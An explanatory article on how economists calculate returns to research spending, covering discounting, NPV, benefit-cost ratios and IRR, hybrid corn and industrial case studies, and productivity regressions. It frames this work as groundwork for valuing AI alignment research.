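# Rate-of-return and cost-benefit studies of research spending, and their use for AI alignment research

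## What a return to research is and how it is calculated

The return to research is what people gain from it compared with what it cost. Economists have estimated such returns since the 1950s, first for agriculture and later for industry, medicine and whole economies. Governments and foundations use the estimates when they argue over how much to spend on research and which kinds to fund. Some of the figures are yearly percentages, like the interest on a savings account. Others are ratios of dollars gained to dollars spent, and in medicine many are prices, such as the cost of one more year of healthy life. A percentage and a ratio for the same project can look very different, so readers need to know how each is calculated before they can interpret the evidence.

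### Who gains, and compared with what

A company that breeds a better seed sells it at a profit. That profit is the private return, the part of the gain kept by whoever paid for the research. Farmers who plant the seed also gain, and so do shoppers if food gets cheaper. The social return is the gain to everyone. Spillovers are the benefits that reach people other than the funder.

Spillovers are the usual argument for public funding. The USDA Economic Research Service explains in *Economic Returns to Public Agricultural Research* that firms choose projects by private return, so they tend to spend too little on research that mostly benefits others. American states have the same problem, because a state whose neighbours will share the benefit has a reason to wait for them to pay. The agency adds that spillovers are often larger for basic research than for development work on products that are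 nearly ready to sell.

Some spillovers are harmful. Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, list "business stealing" among the effects that make social returns hard to calculate, along with imitation and the influence of today's discoveries on later ones. A new product may earn most of its profit by taking customers from an older one, in which case the innovator's gain is largely a rival's loss. Similarly, if nobody taxes or regulates the damage a new technology does, such as pollution, the private return can be higher than the social return, and firms may do too much of that research.

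Each of these gains is the difference between what happened with the research and what would have happened without it. The second, called the counterfactual, cannot be observed. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the British government's manual for judging spending proposals, deals with this by requiring officials to carry a "business as usual" option through to the final comparison. For research, business as usual is hard to describe. An analyst may credit public money with an improvement that private laboratories partly produced, which makes the public return look too high. Assuming that farm productivity would stay level without research can make the return look too low, because pests develop resistance to pesticides and productivity would fall if research stopped. A programme that only keeps yields level may therefore be earning a good return.

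The counterfactual also rules out an often cited benefit of research grants, the rise in other people's incomes when researchers spend their salaries. HM Treasury tells officials to leave this effect out when they compare options, because almost any public spending produces it.

### Discounting and the three measures

Research costs come early and benefits late, often decades late. Analysts put the two on one scale by discounting, which gives a later benefit less weight than an earlier one. With a yearly discount rate r, a benefit B that arrives in year t has a present value of

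B / (1 + r)^t

At an annual discount rate of 3.5%, £1,000 received in five years has a present value of £842. Analysts normally adjust for inflation separately, before they discount.

Three measures follow. Net present value is a subtraction:

NPV = discounted benefits − discounted costs

The benefit-cost ratio is a division:

BCR = discounted benefits / discounted costs

The internal rate of return, or IRR, turns the problem round. The analyst does not choose a discount rate and instead solves for the rate at which discounted benefits equal discounted costs. For a cost C paid now and benefits B₁, B₂ and so on up to year L, the IRR is the r that satisfies

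C = B₁/(1 + r) + B₂/(1 + r)² + … + B_L/(1 + r)^L

If the benefit is the same every year and never ends, this simplifies to r = B/C. A dollar that produces 50 cents a year forever has an IRR of 50%. For any other pattern of benefits, a computer has to search for r.

NPV and the BCR depend on the discount rate, and governments disagree about what it should be. One common reason for discounting is that people prefer benefits sooner and expect to be richer later, when an extra pound will matter less to them. Another is that the money could have earned a return in the private sector. Britain switched from the second reason to the first in 2003, according to a policy paper by HM Treasury. Its standard rate was then 3.5% for the first 30 years of a project, until ministers cut it to 3% in autumn 2026 after a review co-led by a University of York professor (University of York, 2026). The United States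 has moved in the other direction. Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, withdrew the 2023 federal guidance and restored the 1992 version. When the 1992 version was last in force, its base rate was 7%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Benefit-Cost Analysis and the Discount Rate for the Corps of Engineers' Water Resource Projects*.

### A million dollars now, ten million later

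Take a research project that costs $1 million today and yields a single benefit of $10 million in 20 years.

| Discount rate | Present value of the benefit | NPV | BCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $5.54 million | $4.54 million | 5.5 |
| 7% | $2.58 million | $1.58 million | 2.6 |
| 10% | $1.49 million | $0.49 million | 1.5 |
| 12.2% | $1.00 million | 0 | 1.0 |

The last row is the IRR. The money grows tenfold in 20 years, so (1 + r)^20 = 10 and r is about 12.2%. The same project can be reported as "a 12% return" or as "$5.50 back for every dollar."

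The IRR is very sensitive to timing. If the $10 million arrives after 10 years, the IRR rises to about 25.9%, while the BCR at 3% rises only from 5.5 to 7.4. The IRR is less sensitive to the size of the benefit. Doubling the benefit to $20 million in year 20 doubles the BCR but raises the IRR only to 16.2%. An economist who estimates the benefit correctly but the delay wrongly can therefore publish a badly wrong IRR. The results also depend on how many years the analyst counts. HM Treasury's standard period for proposals other than buildings and infrastructure is 10 years, which would include the whole cost of this project and none of its benefit, though officials can agree a longer period for research.

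Research can also fail. For public spending, analysts generally use the average result over all possible outcomes, on the view that a government with many projects can absorb the failures. To break even, the project needs an 18% chance of producing its $10 million at a 3% discount rate, and a 67% chance at a 10% rate.

The counterfactual can change the result more than any of this. If another laboratory would have made the same discovery five years later, the $10 million would have arrived in year 25 anyway, and the project only brings the benefit forward by five years. At 3%, that is worth $5.54 million minus $4.78 million, or about $0.76 million, which is less than the project cost. The project has no IRR, because no discount rate brings the gain up to $1 million. If the other laboratory were ten years behind instead, the BCR at 3% would be 1.4, so whether the project appears worthwhile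 depends on a guess about what other researchers would have done two decades from now.

### When the measures disagree

The three measures can rank the same projects differently. Here is the first project, A, beside two others, with NPV and BCR calculated at a 3% discount rate.

| Project | Cost now | Benefit | NPV | BCR | IRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $10 million in year 20 | $4.5 million | 5.5 | 12.2% |
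| B | $1 million | $2 million in year 3 | $0.8 million | 1.8 | 26.0% |
| C | $10 million | $40 million in year 20 | $12.1 million | 2.2 | 7.2% |

Each project ranks first on one measure. B has the highest IRR because it pays quickly, but 26% for three years is better than 12.2% for twenty only if the $2 million can be reinvested immediately in something nearly as good. The modified internal rate of return assumes an ordinary rate for that second investment. C has the highest NPV mostly because it is big. The choice between A and B also depends on the discount rate. Above roughly 9.9%, B has a higher NPV and BCR than A, as well as a higher IRR.

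Official guidance mostly favours NPV. The Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* treats the IRR as useful supplementary information. There is a good case for using the BCR when a funder has a fixed budget, since ten projects like A would cost the same as C and do far more good, although it is difficult to find ten such projects.

That difficulty is the reason to distinguish average from marginal returns. The average return is the total benefit of a body of research divided by its total cost, and the marginal return is the benefit of the next dollar spent.

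A funder deciding whether to expand a programme needs the marginal return, which may be much lower than the average if the best ideas are already funded. Some models assume logarithmic returns, where each doubling of total spending adds the same benefit. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, a funder using marginal returns would move money from applied to basic research while basic research has the higher marginal return, and stop when the two are equal. It also warns that most published rates describe past research and apply to new spending only if the research system keeps performing as it did.

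Even a reliable marginal return needs something to be compared with. The agency puts the usual real, risk-free rate of interest at 3 to 5%, and project A clears that easily. It also cites a 1985 argument by the economist Glenn Fox that the right comparison is the social return on other investments, which he estimated at 17.8 to 22.8% a year for American firms. By that standard project A is a poor use of money. I̶n̶

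### Putting numbers on health and life

Medical research needs a unit for health, and the common one is the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health or its equivalent. Health economists score each year between 0, for a state as bad as death, and 1, for full health, and then add up the years. Some scales go below 0. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a speaker compares ten years at 0.8 with five years at 1 followed by five at 0.3. The first life contains 8 QALYs and the second 6.5.

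Cost per QALY is the extra cost of a programme divided by the QALYs it adds, again compared with the counterfactual. A $1 million programme that raises 100 people's quality of life from 0.6 to 0.8 for five years adds 100 QALYs, at $10,000 each. Cost per QALY can be used to rank health programmes, but deciding whether any of them is worth the money also requires putting a value on a QALY. The same limit applies to measures such as "injuries prevented per dollar".

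Economists price avoided deaths using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount that people or governments pay to prevent one expected death. They infer it from what people pay to reduce small risks, not from the price anyone would put on their own certain death. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $10 million.

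Two reasons for discounting money do not apply to health. People cannot save a healthy year and earn interest on it, and an extra year of life does not lose value to them because they have become richer. For the second reason, HM Treasury discounts effects on health and life at 1.5% a year, and most other things at 3.5%, in the February 2026 edition of its manual. Over 20 years, 100 QALYs are discounted to 74 at the lower rate and to 50 at the higher one.

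### Alignment research and the available evidence

AI alignment research is research on making AI systems reliably do what their developers or users intend. A funder might want to estimate its return because the same money could go to medicine or other work on catastrophic risks, and because its main hoped-for benefit, a lower chance of disaster, has no market price.

Economists have studied the returns to research in older fields in several ways. Case studies follow a single innovation from the laboratory to its users, and statistical studies relate research spending to productivity across farms, firms or whole economies. Other studies use unplanned changes in research budgets, which come closer to an experiment. Economists have also measured the delay between spending and benefit, valued the health gains from medical research, and reviewed hundreds of published estimates to see why so many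 are so high. The tools for future research are models of how returns fall as funding grows, methods for valuing an answer before anyone has it, and the explicit guesses that some grantmakers write down when they expect most of their projects to fail.

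## Case studies of single innovations

The simplest way to estimate a return to research is to choose one innovation and compare what it cost to develop with what people gained from it. Economists first did this for farming, when *Research Costs and Social Returns* (Griliches 1958) studied hybrid corn. In the 1970s, Edwin Mansfield and his students at the University of Pennsylvania extended the approach to manufacturing. Both studies found high returns and valued the gains with the economic-surplus method.

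### The economic-surplus method

Suppose a new metal makes refrigerators cheaper to produce. To value the metal, an economist starts with the supply and demand curves for refrigerators. The supply curve gives the price at which manufacturers will sell each quantity, and the demand curve gives the price buyers will pay for each quantity. The new metal lowers the supply curve because manufacturers can now sell the same number for less. The gain to society in a given year is the area under the demand curve and between the old and new supply curves.

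Buyers and sellers share that gain. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most buyers would be willing to pay and what they do pay. Producer surplus is the difference between what sellers receive and what the goods cost them to make. The economist estimates the increase in both for each year, subtracts any research costs paid that year, and calculates an IRR from the yearly totals.

Mansfield (1996), in *Estimating Social and Private Returns from Innovations*, sets out a simple version in which the industry using the new product is competitive and its supply curve is flat. The price falls from P₁ to P₂, and buyers then take Q₂ units a year. Consumers gain

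(P₁ − P₂) × Q₂ × (1 − ½Kn)

Here K is the price cut as a fraction of the new price, and n is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in sales for a 1% change in price. The last bracket corrects for people who buy only because the price fell, since they gain less than the full price cut. K is usually small, so a bad estimate of n has little effect on the result.

The innovator's profit is added to this. Refrigerator makers pay it as part of the metal's price, but it uses up no labour or materials, so it is a transfer rather than a cost to society.

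If the price falls from $102 to $100, buyers take 10 million refrigerators a year and n is 1, consumers gain $19.8 million a year. If the innovator also makes $1 of profit per refrigerator, the social benefit is $29.8 million and the private benefit is $10 million. If the makers of the old metal would have earned $4 million from the same customers, that amount is subtracted from the social benefit, which deals with the "business stealing" problem. If rivals copy the new metal, their profits are added.

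### Hybrid corn

Hybrid corn is a cross between two inbred lines. Breeders create an inbred line by fertilising corn plants with their own pollen for many generations. The inbred plants yield poorly, but some crosses between them yield more than ordinary corn. The advantage fades in the next generation, so farmers have to buy new seed every year. Hybrids covered about 0.1% of American corn land in 1933 and 96% in 1960.

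Griliches counted both public and private research on hybrids. The costs continued for decades because each farming region needed its own breeding programme to find a hybrid that suited it. He called hybridisation the "invention of a method of invention", a phrase that Evenson and Kislev (2005) take up in *The Evenson-Kislev "Research As Search" Model and the Green Revolution*.

To estimate the benefits, he needed the yield of hybrids relative to open-pollinated corn, the kind farmers had grown before. According to Sutch's *Adoption of Hybrid Corn*, he treated hybrids as superior from 1935 onward and assumed that they needed no significant extra equipment or yearly inputs. A higher yield from the same inputs means a lower cost per bushel, to which the surplus method can then be applied.

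The study produced two well-known figures that seem to contradict each other: a return of about 700% a year and an internal rate of return of 35 to 40%. Lewontin (1986), in *The Political Economy of Hybrid Corn*, describes the 700% figure as a political weapon for the agricultural research establishment. Diamond (2004), in *Zvi Griliches's Contributions to the Economics of Technology and Growth*, gives the social return as 40%.

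Both figures can be right, because they treat the wait for benefits differently. For the 700% figure, Griliches added ordinary interest to past research costs and compared the total with a yearly flow of benefits. That flow combined the benefits he expected in each future year with the yearly interest on past benefits, which he added up with interest and treated as a permanent deposit.

A hypothetical project gives nearly the same pair of results. It costs $1 million today, produces nothing for 12 years and then yields $22 million a year forever. At 10% interest, the $1 million grows to $3.14 million by the time the benefits begin, and the yearly benefit is 700% of that amount. The project's IRR is 39.7%. At that rate, the $1 million grows to about $55 million over the 12 years, and $22 million a year just covers the interest.

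The 700% figure applies an interest rate of 10% a year to the delay between spending and benefits, while the IRR applies almost 40%. The 700% figure doesn't mean that a dollar put into corn breeding would have returned eight dollars a year later. The project's BCR at a 10% discount rate is 70, which is probably the easiest of the three numbers to interpret. According to *Recalibrating the reported returns to agricultural R&D*, Griliches also reported a BCR and was sceptical of the IRR.

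### Seventeen industrial innovations

Nobody had made estimates like this outside agriculture until the 1970s. *Social and Private Rates of Return from Industrial Innovations* (Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues, 1977) covered 17 innovations, most of them routine improvements, in industries that included machine tools, paper, thread, electronics and household cleaners. The median social return was 56% a year and the median private return was 25%.

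The researchers interviewed executives at the innovating firms and at firms that used the new products, and read internal reports to find out how far costs had fallen. They got profit figures from the innovators' financial records. The cost of each innovation included factories, equipment and marketing as well as research. Research was often a small part of the total, so the 56% is a return on developing and launching a product, and only partly a return on research.

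The researchers also had to ask what would have happened if the firm had not produced the innovation. In most cases, executives at the firm and its competitors said that nobody else had been working on the same thing. In one case another firm was about to succeed, so the researchers counted benefits only up to the date when that firm would have produced the innovation. To be cautious, they also ignored all benefits after 1973 for most of the innovations, and used low forecasts up to 1980 for the newest ones.

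The National Science Foundation then paid two other groups to repeat the study on new samples. Mansfield gives the results in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*.

| Study | Innovations | Median social return | Median private return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mansfield and colleagues, 1977 | 17 | 56% | 25% |
| Nathan Associates, 1978 | 20 | 70% | 36% |
| Foster Associates, 1978 | 20 | 99% | 24% |

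The social return is well above the private return in all three studies. The size of the gap is much less certain, because the median social returns range from 56% to 99% and each is based on 20 or fewer cases.

### The missing failures

One objection to these case studies is that economists choose innovations that worked. Mansfield made this point in *Microeconomic Policy and Technological Change* about hybrid corn, which everyone knew in advance to be "a gusher, not a dry hole." A high return on a successful innovation is weak evidence about the return on research overall, which includes the failures.

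Griliches's costs included some failures, because they covered hybrid corn research in general and most of the crosses that breeders try fail. They did not include failed research on other crops or methods. With a BCR of 70, one success and 69 equally expensive projects that produced nothing would together break even at a 10% discount rate. But we can't tell from the hybrid corn study whether there were 10 or 500 such failures for every success.

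Mansfield's team asked each firm how much it spent on projects that never reached the market for every dollar spent on ones that did, and increased the research costs accordingly. They also added what other firms spent on failed attempts at the same innovation. Mansfield reports that the returns changed "remarkably little" even if the true research costs were ten times as high as estimated and the development costs twice as high.

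Mansfield also rejected the claim that the sample contained only successful innovations. His team picked at random from the cooperating firms' recent innovations, and a substantial number had low or negative private returns. Some firms refused to take part because they did not want to reveal their data, but he later doubted that such refusals had much to do with how valuable a firm's innovations were to society.

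Probably the best evidence on this point comes from a large company that kept an inventory of its innovations from 1960 to 1972. Mansfield reports that its total spending on innovation, including the failures, earned an average private return of 19%, and the social return was at least about double that. These returns are lower than the medians for individual innovations but still high, though they come from a single, successful company.

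None of these corrections accounts for research that failed everywhere. If several laboratories spent years on an idea and none produced anything, there is no innovation to sample, so no study includes their spending in its costs.

### What would have happened without hybrids

Another objection, from the evolutionary geneticist Lewontin, is that economists counted gains with other causes as benefits of hybridisation. While hybrids were spreading, farmers were also buying machinery, using more fertiliser and changing their crop rotations, and the government was putting more effort into plant breeding than ever before. He notes that yields of wheat, which was not a hybrid crop, rose by 4.4% a year from 1937 to 1945, while corn yields rose by only 2.8%.

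This is a good argument against anyone who credits hybrids with the whole rise in corn yields. It is weaker against Griliches, who compared hybrids with open-pollinated corn. Two kinds of corn grown side by side in a trial get the same weather and fertiliser. Lewontin himself describes one set of trials, the Iowa Corn Yield Test, as carefully planned, and in its early results hybrids yielded 7 to 11% more. That is far below the 25 to 50% that some breeders claimed, but it is a real gain on a very large crop.

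A smaller gain would also have a limited effect on the IRR. Halving the hypothetical project's yearly benefit, to $11 million, cuts the 700% figure to 350% but lowers the IRR only from about 40% to 34%. For actual hybrids, the drop in the IRR would be somewhat larger, because farmers had to buy seed every year whatever the yield gain.

Lewontin's more serious argument is that public research went almost entirely into hybrids and neglected mass selection, which means saving seed from the most productive plants, growing it together and repeating the process. He thinks mass selection would have been simpler and quicker, but as late as 1955 there were hardly any data on how well it worked. Hybrids were instead competing with open-pollinated corn, which was easy to beat because breeders before the 1920s had mostly selected for handsome ears that would win prizes at shows, and yields had suffered.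 In Lewontin's account, hybrids won because farmers could not save the seed, which gave seed companies a permanent market.

Some evidence supports the view that selection could have worked. The international maize centre CIMMYT first concentrated on improved open-pollinated varieties for developing countries, according to Evenson and Kislev, and most of the new crop varieties of the Green Revolution came from similar crossing and selection. In some regions farmers adopted the new varieties about as fast as Iowa farmers had adopted hybrids. But these programmes came decades later and do not show what mass selection would have done for American farmers in the 1930s.

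The return depends heavily on that unknown. If mass selection would have delivered the same gain ten years after hybrids did, the invented project's BCR falls from 70 to 43, but its IRR hardly changes because it depends mostly on the early years. If mass selection would have delivered the gain by the same date, hybrid research added nothing, and its true return was negative however much corn yields rose.

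Lewontin also calls Griliches's reasoning circular because it assumes that hybrids increase yields. He is right that the surplus method cannot test this, because it takes the yield gain from field evidence and converts it into money. He also objects to the profits of seed companies, which in 1986 sold seed for $70 to $80 a bushel when it cost about $15 to produce. The surplus method counts a company's profit and a shopper's saving equally, so this objection is more about who gained than about how much society gained.

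Lewontin accepts that the public breeding effort was unprecedented and that better breeding can raise yields, so the dispute is mostly about which kind of breeding deserved the money. Corn breeding as a whole very probably paid for itself, but it is still unclear how much of the return came from hybridisation.

### From past successes to the next project

Case studies are good evidence that some research has repaid its cost many times. Mansfield's studies are also good evidence of spillovers, because even the innovations that lost money for their owners tended to have high social returns. The gap between social and private returns was wider for more important innovations and for those that competitors could copy cheaply.

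Case studies of single innovations cannot show what a typical research dollar earns. That would require counting all the spending, including programmes that produced nothing, but a case study starts with a product. The published figures are also average returns, not marginal ones.

It is hard to predict which research projects will have returns as high as hybrid corn's. Mansfield reports that one of the largest American firms forecast the profits from 57 of its new products and processes and updated the forecasts every year. A year after development ended, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of two or more for 62% of the products and half of the processes. Five years after development, these shares had fallen to 15% and 6%. The early forecasts tended to be too low for the most profitable innovations and too high for the others. The firm was forecasting only its own profits, after the technical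 work was complete. Predicting the benefits to everyone before the research has started must be harder.

Mansfield called the existing estimates "very frail reeds on which to base policy conclusions," but he was impressed that so many independent studies agreed. Agreement among case studies is weaker evidence if they all favour successes, but Mansfield also relied on statistical studies, which count an industry's whole research budget, including failures.

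## Statistical studies of productivity and the economy-wide calculation

If firms or states that spend more on research later become more productive, the gain is a return on their whole research budget, including the projects that failed. Griliches (1998), in *The Search for R&D Spillovers*, writes that economists moved from case studies to regressions in large part because they wanted more general results. A regression estimates how one quantity changes with another while holding other things fixed. He adds that case studies expose the economist to criticism from "those who actually know something about the subject."

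### The production-function method

A production function is an equation that relates what a firm, an industry or a country produces to what it uses. Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen (2009), in *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, review the studies that use this one or a close relative:

Y = A × L^α × C^β × K^γ

Y is output, L is labour, C is ordinary capital such as machines and buildings, K is the knowledge stock, and A covers everything else that affects productivity. The exponent γ is an elasticity. If the knowledge stock rises by 1%, output rises by about γ%.

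The economist first has to build K, because nobody can observe it. The usual recipe takes last year's stock, subtracts a fraction δ for knowledge that has become obsolete, and adds this year's research spending:

K this year = (1 − δ) × K last year + research spending

Taking logarithms turns the production function into a sum, so a regression can estimate γ. Many economists first subtract the contributions of labour and capital from output, then relate the remainder, called total factor productivity, to K.

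The last step turns the elasticity into a return:

return = γ × Y / K

Suppose a firm produces $100 million a year with a knowledge stock of $10 million and an elasticity of 0.05. Adding 1% to the stock costs $100,000 and raises output by 0.05%, or $50,000 a year, which is a return of 50%.

A small elasticity can produce a very large return if the research stock is small relative to output. Griliches ran the first regression of this kind in 1964, on farm output in American states in 1949, 1954 and 1959. He found an elasticity of about 0.06 for public research, which he converted to a return of $13 a year for each dollar spent. By the formula above, his research total must have been only about half of one per cent of farm output.

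The size of the stock is partly an assumption, because it depends on δ. Bronwyn Hall (2007), in an earlier paper also titled *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, points out that the rate at which a firm's research loses its value varies and responds to competition, but that most economists use a constant 15% a year. Estimated elasticities tend not to change much with δ, but the stock does. The following example uses a firm with an elasticity of 0.05 that spends 2% of its output on research and increases its research budget by 5% a year.

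| Depreciation rate | Stock as share of output | Gross return | Net return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| 15% | 10% | 50% | 35% |
| 25% | 6.7% | 75% | 50% |

The net return subtracts depreciation, since part of each year's gain only makes up for knowledge that has lost its value. The same firm with the same elasticity can have a net return of 20% or 50%, depending on the depreciation rate, which the economist usually takes from earlier papers.

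Some economists avoid the problem by relating productivity growth directly to research spending as a share of output. This method assumes that knowledge does not depreciate, and Hall and colleagues show that the assumption makes estimates of the gross return too low. If a firm's research budget grows by 10% a year and its knowledge depreciates at 15%, the true gross return is 2.5 times the estimate.

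The right depreciation rate also depends on whether the return is private or social. A firm's income from an invention shrinks when rivals copy it, but society keeps the improvement. A rate that suits the private return is therefore probably too high for the social one.

### Farm research in 48 states

*The Economic Returns to U.S. Public Agricultural Research* (Alston, Andersen and colleagues, 2010) is probably the most careful use of this method in agriculture. It covers the 48 contiguous states from 1949 to 2002. Farm output grew 2.6-fold over that period, while the total quantity of inputs fell slightly. Productivity rose by an average of 1.78% a year, with state averages ranging from 0.84% in Wyoming to 2.48% in North Carolina.

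The team collected figures on each state's public spending on research back to 1890 and on extension back to 1915. Extension is the service that teaches farmers new methods. A state's knowledge stock in a given year was a weighted sum of its spending over the previous 50 years. The team tried 64 patterns of delay and kept the one that fitted the data best.

Farmers in one state also use research from other states. Earlier economists had mostly ignored this or assumed that research reaches only nearby states. Alston and colleagues argue that dairy research in New York is probably of some use in Minnesota and California, so they weighted other states' research by the similarity of what the states produce. If f and h are the shares of each product in the farm output of two states, the weight is

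Σ(f × h) / √(Σf² × Σh²)

The weight is 1 for two states with the same mix of products and 0 for two states with no products in common. A state that produces only milk and a state that produces half milk and half oranges have a weight of 0.71. Research by the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) was weighted in the same way, by how closely each state's mix of products resembled the national mix.

The estimated elasticity was 0.32 for a state's own research and extension and 0.24 for everyone else's. The regression gave each state its own baseline so that permanent advantages such as good soil would not count as effects of research. To calculate a return, the team used the regression to estimate how much farm output an extra $1,000 of spending by one state in 1950 would have added through 2002, first in that state and then in all 48.

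| Average across states | Gain to the state that paid | Gain to all 48 states |
|---|---|---|
| BCR at a 3% discount rate | 21.0 | 32.1 |
| IRR | 18.9% | 22.7% |
| Range of IRRs | 7.4% to 27.6% | 15.3% to 29.1% |

Returns were lowest in Rhode Island and highest in Iowa. The USDA's own research had a benefit-cost ratio of 17.5. The team considers even an internal rate of return of 22.7% unrealistically high and prefers a modified rate of about 10%. The modified rate assumes that farmers and consumers reinvest their gains at 3%.

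These results support the argument that states have a reason to wait for their neighbours to fund research. Wyoming gained $12.70 for each dollar it spent, while the whole country gained $23.60, so almost half of the benefit went to other states.

One reason for doubt is that research spending and farm productivity both rose for most of the twentieth century, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Statistical tests showed that productivity in 41 of the 48 states drifted in a way that can produce false correlations.

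To check for this, Alston and colleagues repeated the regression on year-to-year changes, which removes a shared trend, and in most cases got similar elasticities. They also tested for cointegration, meaning that two drifting series keep returning to a stable relationship. When they allowed for events that affect many states at once, six of the eight tests indicated cointegration. The two that did not were of a kind the team considers less reliable.

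The checks make a pure coincidence unlikely but leave some results uncertain. In the regression on yearly changes, the average national BCR for state research was still about 32. The BCR for a state's own gain from its research fell by half, to 10.7, and the BCR for USDA research almost doubled, to 33.7. The estimate of the national gain from state research is therefore more reliable than the estimate of how that gain is divided between the state that paid and the others.

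Private research is the most obvious other factor that could have raised productivity while public research was growing. The team left it out because nobody had data going back far enough. They argue that farmers pay for private research in the price of seed and machinery, so much of its effect would appear as more expensive inputs rather than higher productivity. They also note that Huffman and Evenson (2006) found no statistically significant effect from a patent-based measure of private research. However, patents are a rough measure of research, and the team accepts that private and foreign research may account for as much as half of the total benefits.

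A simple calculation can estimate the return without a regression. At 1949 productivity, American farmers in 2002 would have produced only 39% of their actual output of $173 billion. The team divided the value of all productivity gains since 1949 by public spending on research and extension from 1929 to 1982, with 3% interest on both. The ratio was 25.6, or 12.8 if public research gets half the credit.

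This is strong evidence that public farm research paid for itself, but weaker evidence that its BCR was 32. When the team made the same calculation state by state, the average was 30.4 if public research was credited with all of the growth and 15.2 if it was credited with half. The regression result therefore matches the simple method's only if public research caused nearly all of the growth.

### Firms that share ideas and firms that share customers

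In studies of firms, economists estimate the private return from a firm's own research and the spillovers from other firms' research. Jones and Summers, citing a review by Hall and colleagues, say private returns are most likely between 20% and 30% a year. Estimates of spillovers vary much more, from large gains to little or none.

Hall and colleagues warn that the return to research depends on what competitors do and on the state of the economy, and that a firm can predict neither when it sets its research budget. The return is therefore not a "scientific constant," and there is no reason to expect the same figure in different industries or decades.

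Some of the variation comes from the data. A scientist's salary appears in both the firm's research budget and its wage bill, and economists who don't remove it from the wage bill usually get an elasticity that is too low. Ignoring workers' qualifications makes the elasticity too high, because firms that do a lot of research also employ more highly qualified people, who would be productive anyway. In comparisons between French manufacturing firms, accounting for qualifications cut the elasticity by about half.

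The measurement of output can matter even more. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing sales by a price index. If computers become twice as fast and sell for the same price, an index that ignores speed will miss the improvement. Hall and colleagues describe a test by Griliches, who compared American industries from 1973 to 1989 and found a return to research of 35.7%. At the time, computers were the only industry whose price index allowed for better quality. When he left computers out, the return fell to 13.4%. When he then corrected the figures for semiconductors and medicines, it rose to 34.8% even without computers, so most of the apparent difference in returns came from the price indexes.

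Errors in price data can also look like spillovers. If banks buy better computers at prices that do not reflect the improvement, banking appears to become more productive because of the computer industry's research. Griliches does not count this as a true knowledge spillover, because no research team has borrowed an idea from another. The gain to society is real, but a regression may attribute it to the wrong industry.

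Reverse causation is harder to deal with. A firm that is growing quickly may spend more on research because it can afford to. Also, when a new technology becomes available, every firm in the field may increase its research and sales at the same time, and the regression will then show a spillover even if no firm learned anything from the others.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) address this in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* by using changes in federal and state tax incentives. A tax credit makes research cheaper for some firms than for others, for reasons mostly unrelated to how promising their projects are. The economists found that firms did more research when it became cheaper for them, and that both they and other firms working on similar technology then did better.

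They also separated knowledge spillovers from business stealing. For each firm, they measured how close other firms were in technology and, separately, in the products they sold. A maker of car batteries and a maker of phone batteries, for example, may learn from each other's chemistry without competing for customers, while two furniture companies may compete for the same customers but have no technology to share. With enough pairs of firms of both kinds, a regression can estimate both the gain from a technological neighbour's research and the loss from a rival's. When all outside research is combined into one total, the gains and losses partly cancel, which may be one reason some earlier studies found so little effect.

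They found that knowledge spillovers were much larger than business stealing. Jones and Summers give the private return as 21% and the social return, after subtracting rivals' losses, as 55%. Smaller firms had lower social returns because they tend to work in technological niches where fewer other firms can use what they learn.

These figures are close to Mansfield's medians of 25% and 56%, although his costs covered more than research. The tax evidence is much less vulnerable to reverse causation than an ordinary regression, but a state might still introduce a tax credit because its industries are already doing well. The estimate also leaves out research in universities and government laboratories, and any benefits to firms too distant for the economists' measures to detect.

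### Stopping research for a year

Regressions on whole countries can capture those distant benefits. Jones and Summers describe a 1995 study by Coe and Helpman of 22 rich countries. The return to a country's own research averaged 123% in the G7 countries and 85% in the other 15, and spillovers to other countries added another 30%. Later studies of the same kind found positive returns of very different sizes.

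Relying on any of these figures would be unwise. Economists who study firms can compare them within the same year, which removes the effects of a recession or a change in how statisticians measure prices. Hall and colleagues say that no such comparison is available for the economy as a whole, and that the analysis is effectively impossible without it. Governments and firms also change their research budgets in response to booms and recessions.

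Jones and Summers use a thought experiment in place of a regression. Imagine that a country stops all research for one year and then carries out exactly the same projects a year late. It saves a year of research spending. It also reaches every later level of productivity one year late, so if incomes normally grow at a rate g, it is poorer by g in every future year than it would have been. At a discount rate r, a permanent loss of g has a present value of g/r. If x/y is the share of output that the country spends on research, the benefit-cost ratio is

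BCR = (g / r) / (x / y)

This calculation leaves out the fact that the loss grows with the economy and that the pause also delays all later research spending. Including both effects multiplies the benefit and the cost by the same factor, r/(r − g), so their ratio stays the same.

For the United States, Jones and Summers use long-run growth of 1.8% a year in income per person, research spending of 2.7% of GDP and a discount rate of 5%. The benefit is 0.018/0.05, or 36% of a year's output. Dividing this by 0.027 gives a benefit-cost ratio of 13.3, or $13.30 of benefits per dollar of research. The ratio is 19.0 at a discount rate of 3.5% and 9.5 at 7%. The IRR is the growth rate divided by the research share, or 67%.

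The calculation includes failed projects, because spending on them is part of the 2.7%. It also accounts for business stealing, since a sale that moves from one firm to another does not change GDP. It includes slow and distant benefits of basic research that studies of firms miss. Jones and Summers then change the assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | BCR | IRR |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13.3 | 67% |
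| Benefits start after 6.5 years | 9.6 | 20% |
| Benefits start after 20 years | 4.9 | 11% |
| Costs include net business investment | 5.3 | 27% |
| Costs include all investment that raises capital per person | 4.0 | 20% |
| Health research left out of the costs | 16.7 | 83% |
| Benefits include longer lives | 15.8 | 79% |

The 6.5-year delay is the spending-weighted average of three years for product development, six for applied research and 20 for basic research. As in the earlier examples, delay affects the IRR much more than the BCR.

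The case for including capital investment is that many ideas are useless until somebody builds them into equipment. A better microprocessor design raises productivity only after a factory has made the chips and a business has bought them. Net business investment averages 4.0% of GDP, which brings the total cost to 6.7%. Jones and Summers estimate that all the investment needed to raise capital per person comes to 6.3%, which would instead bring the total to 9.0%. With investment included, the formula gives a combined return on research and investment and cannot separate the two.

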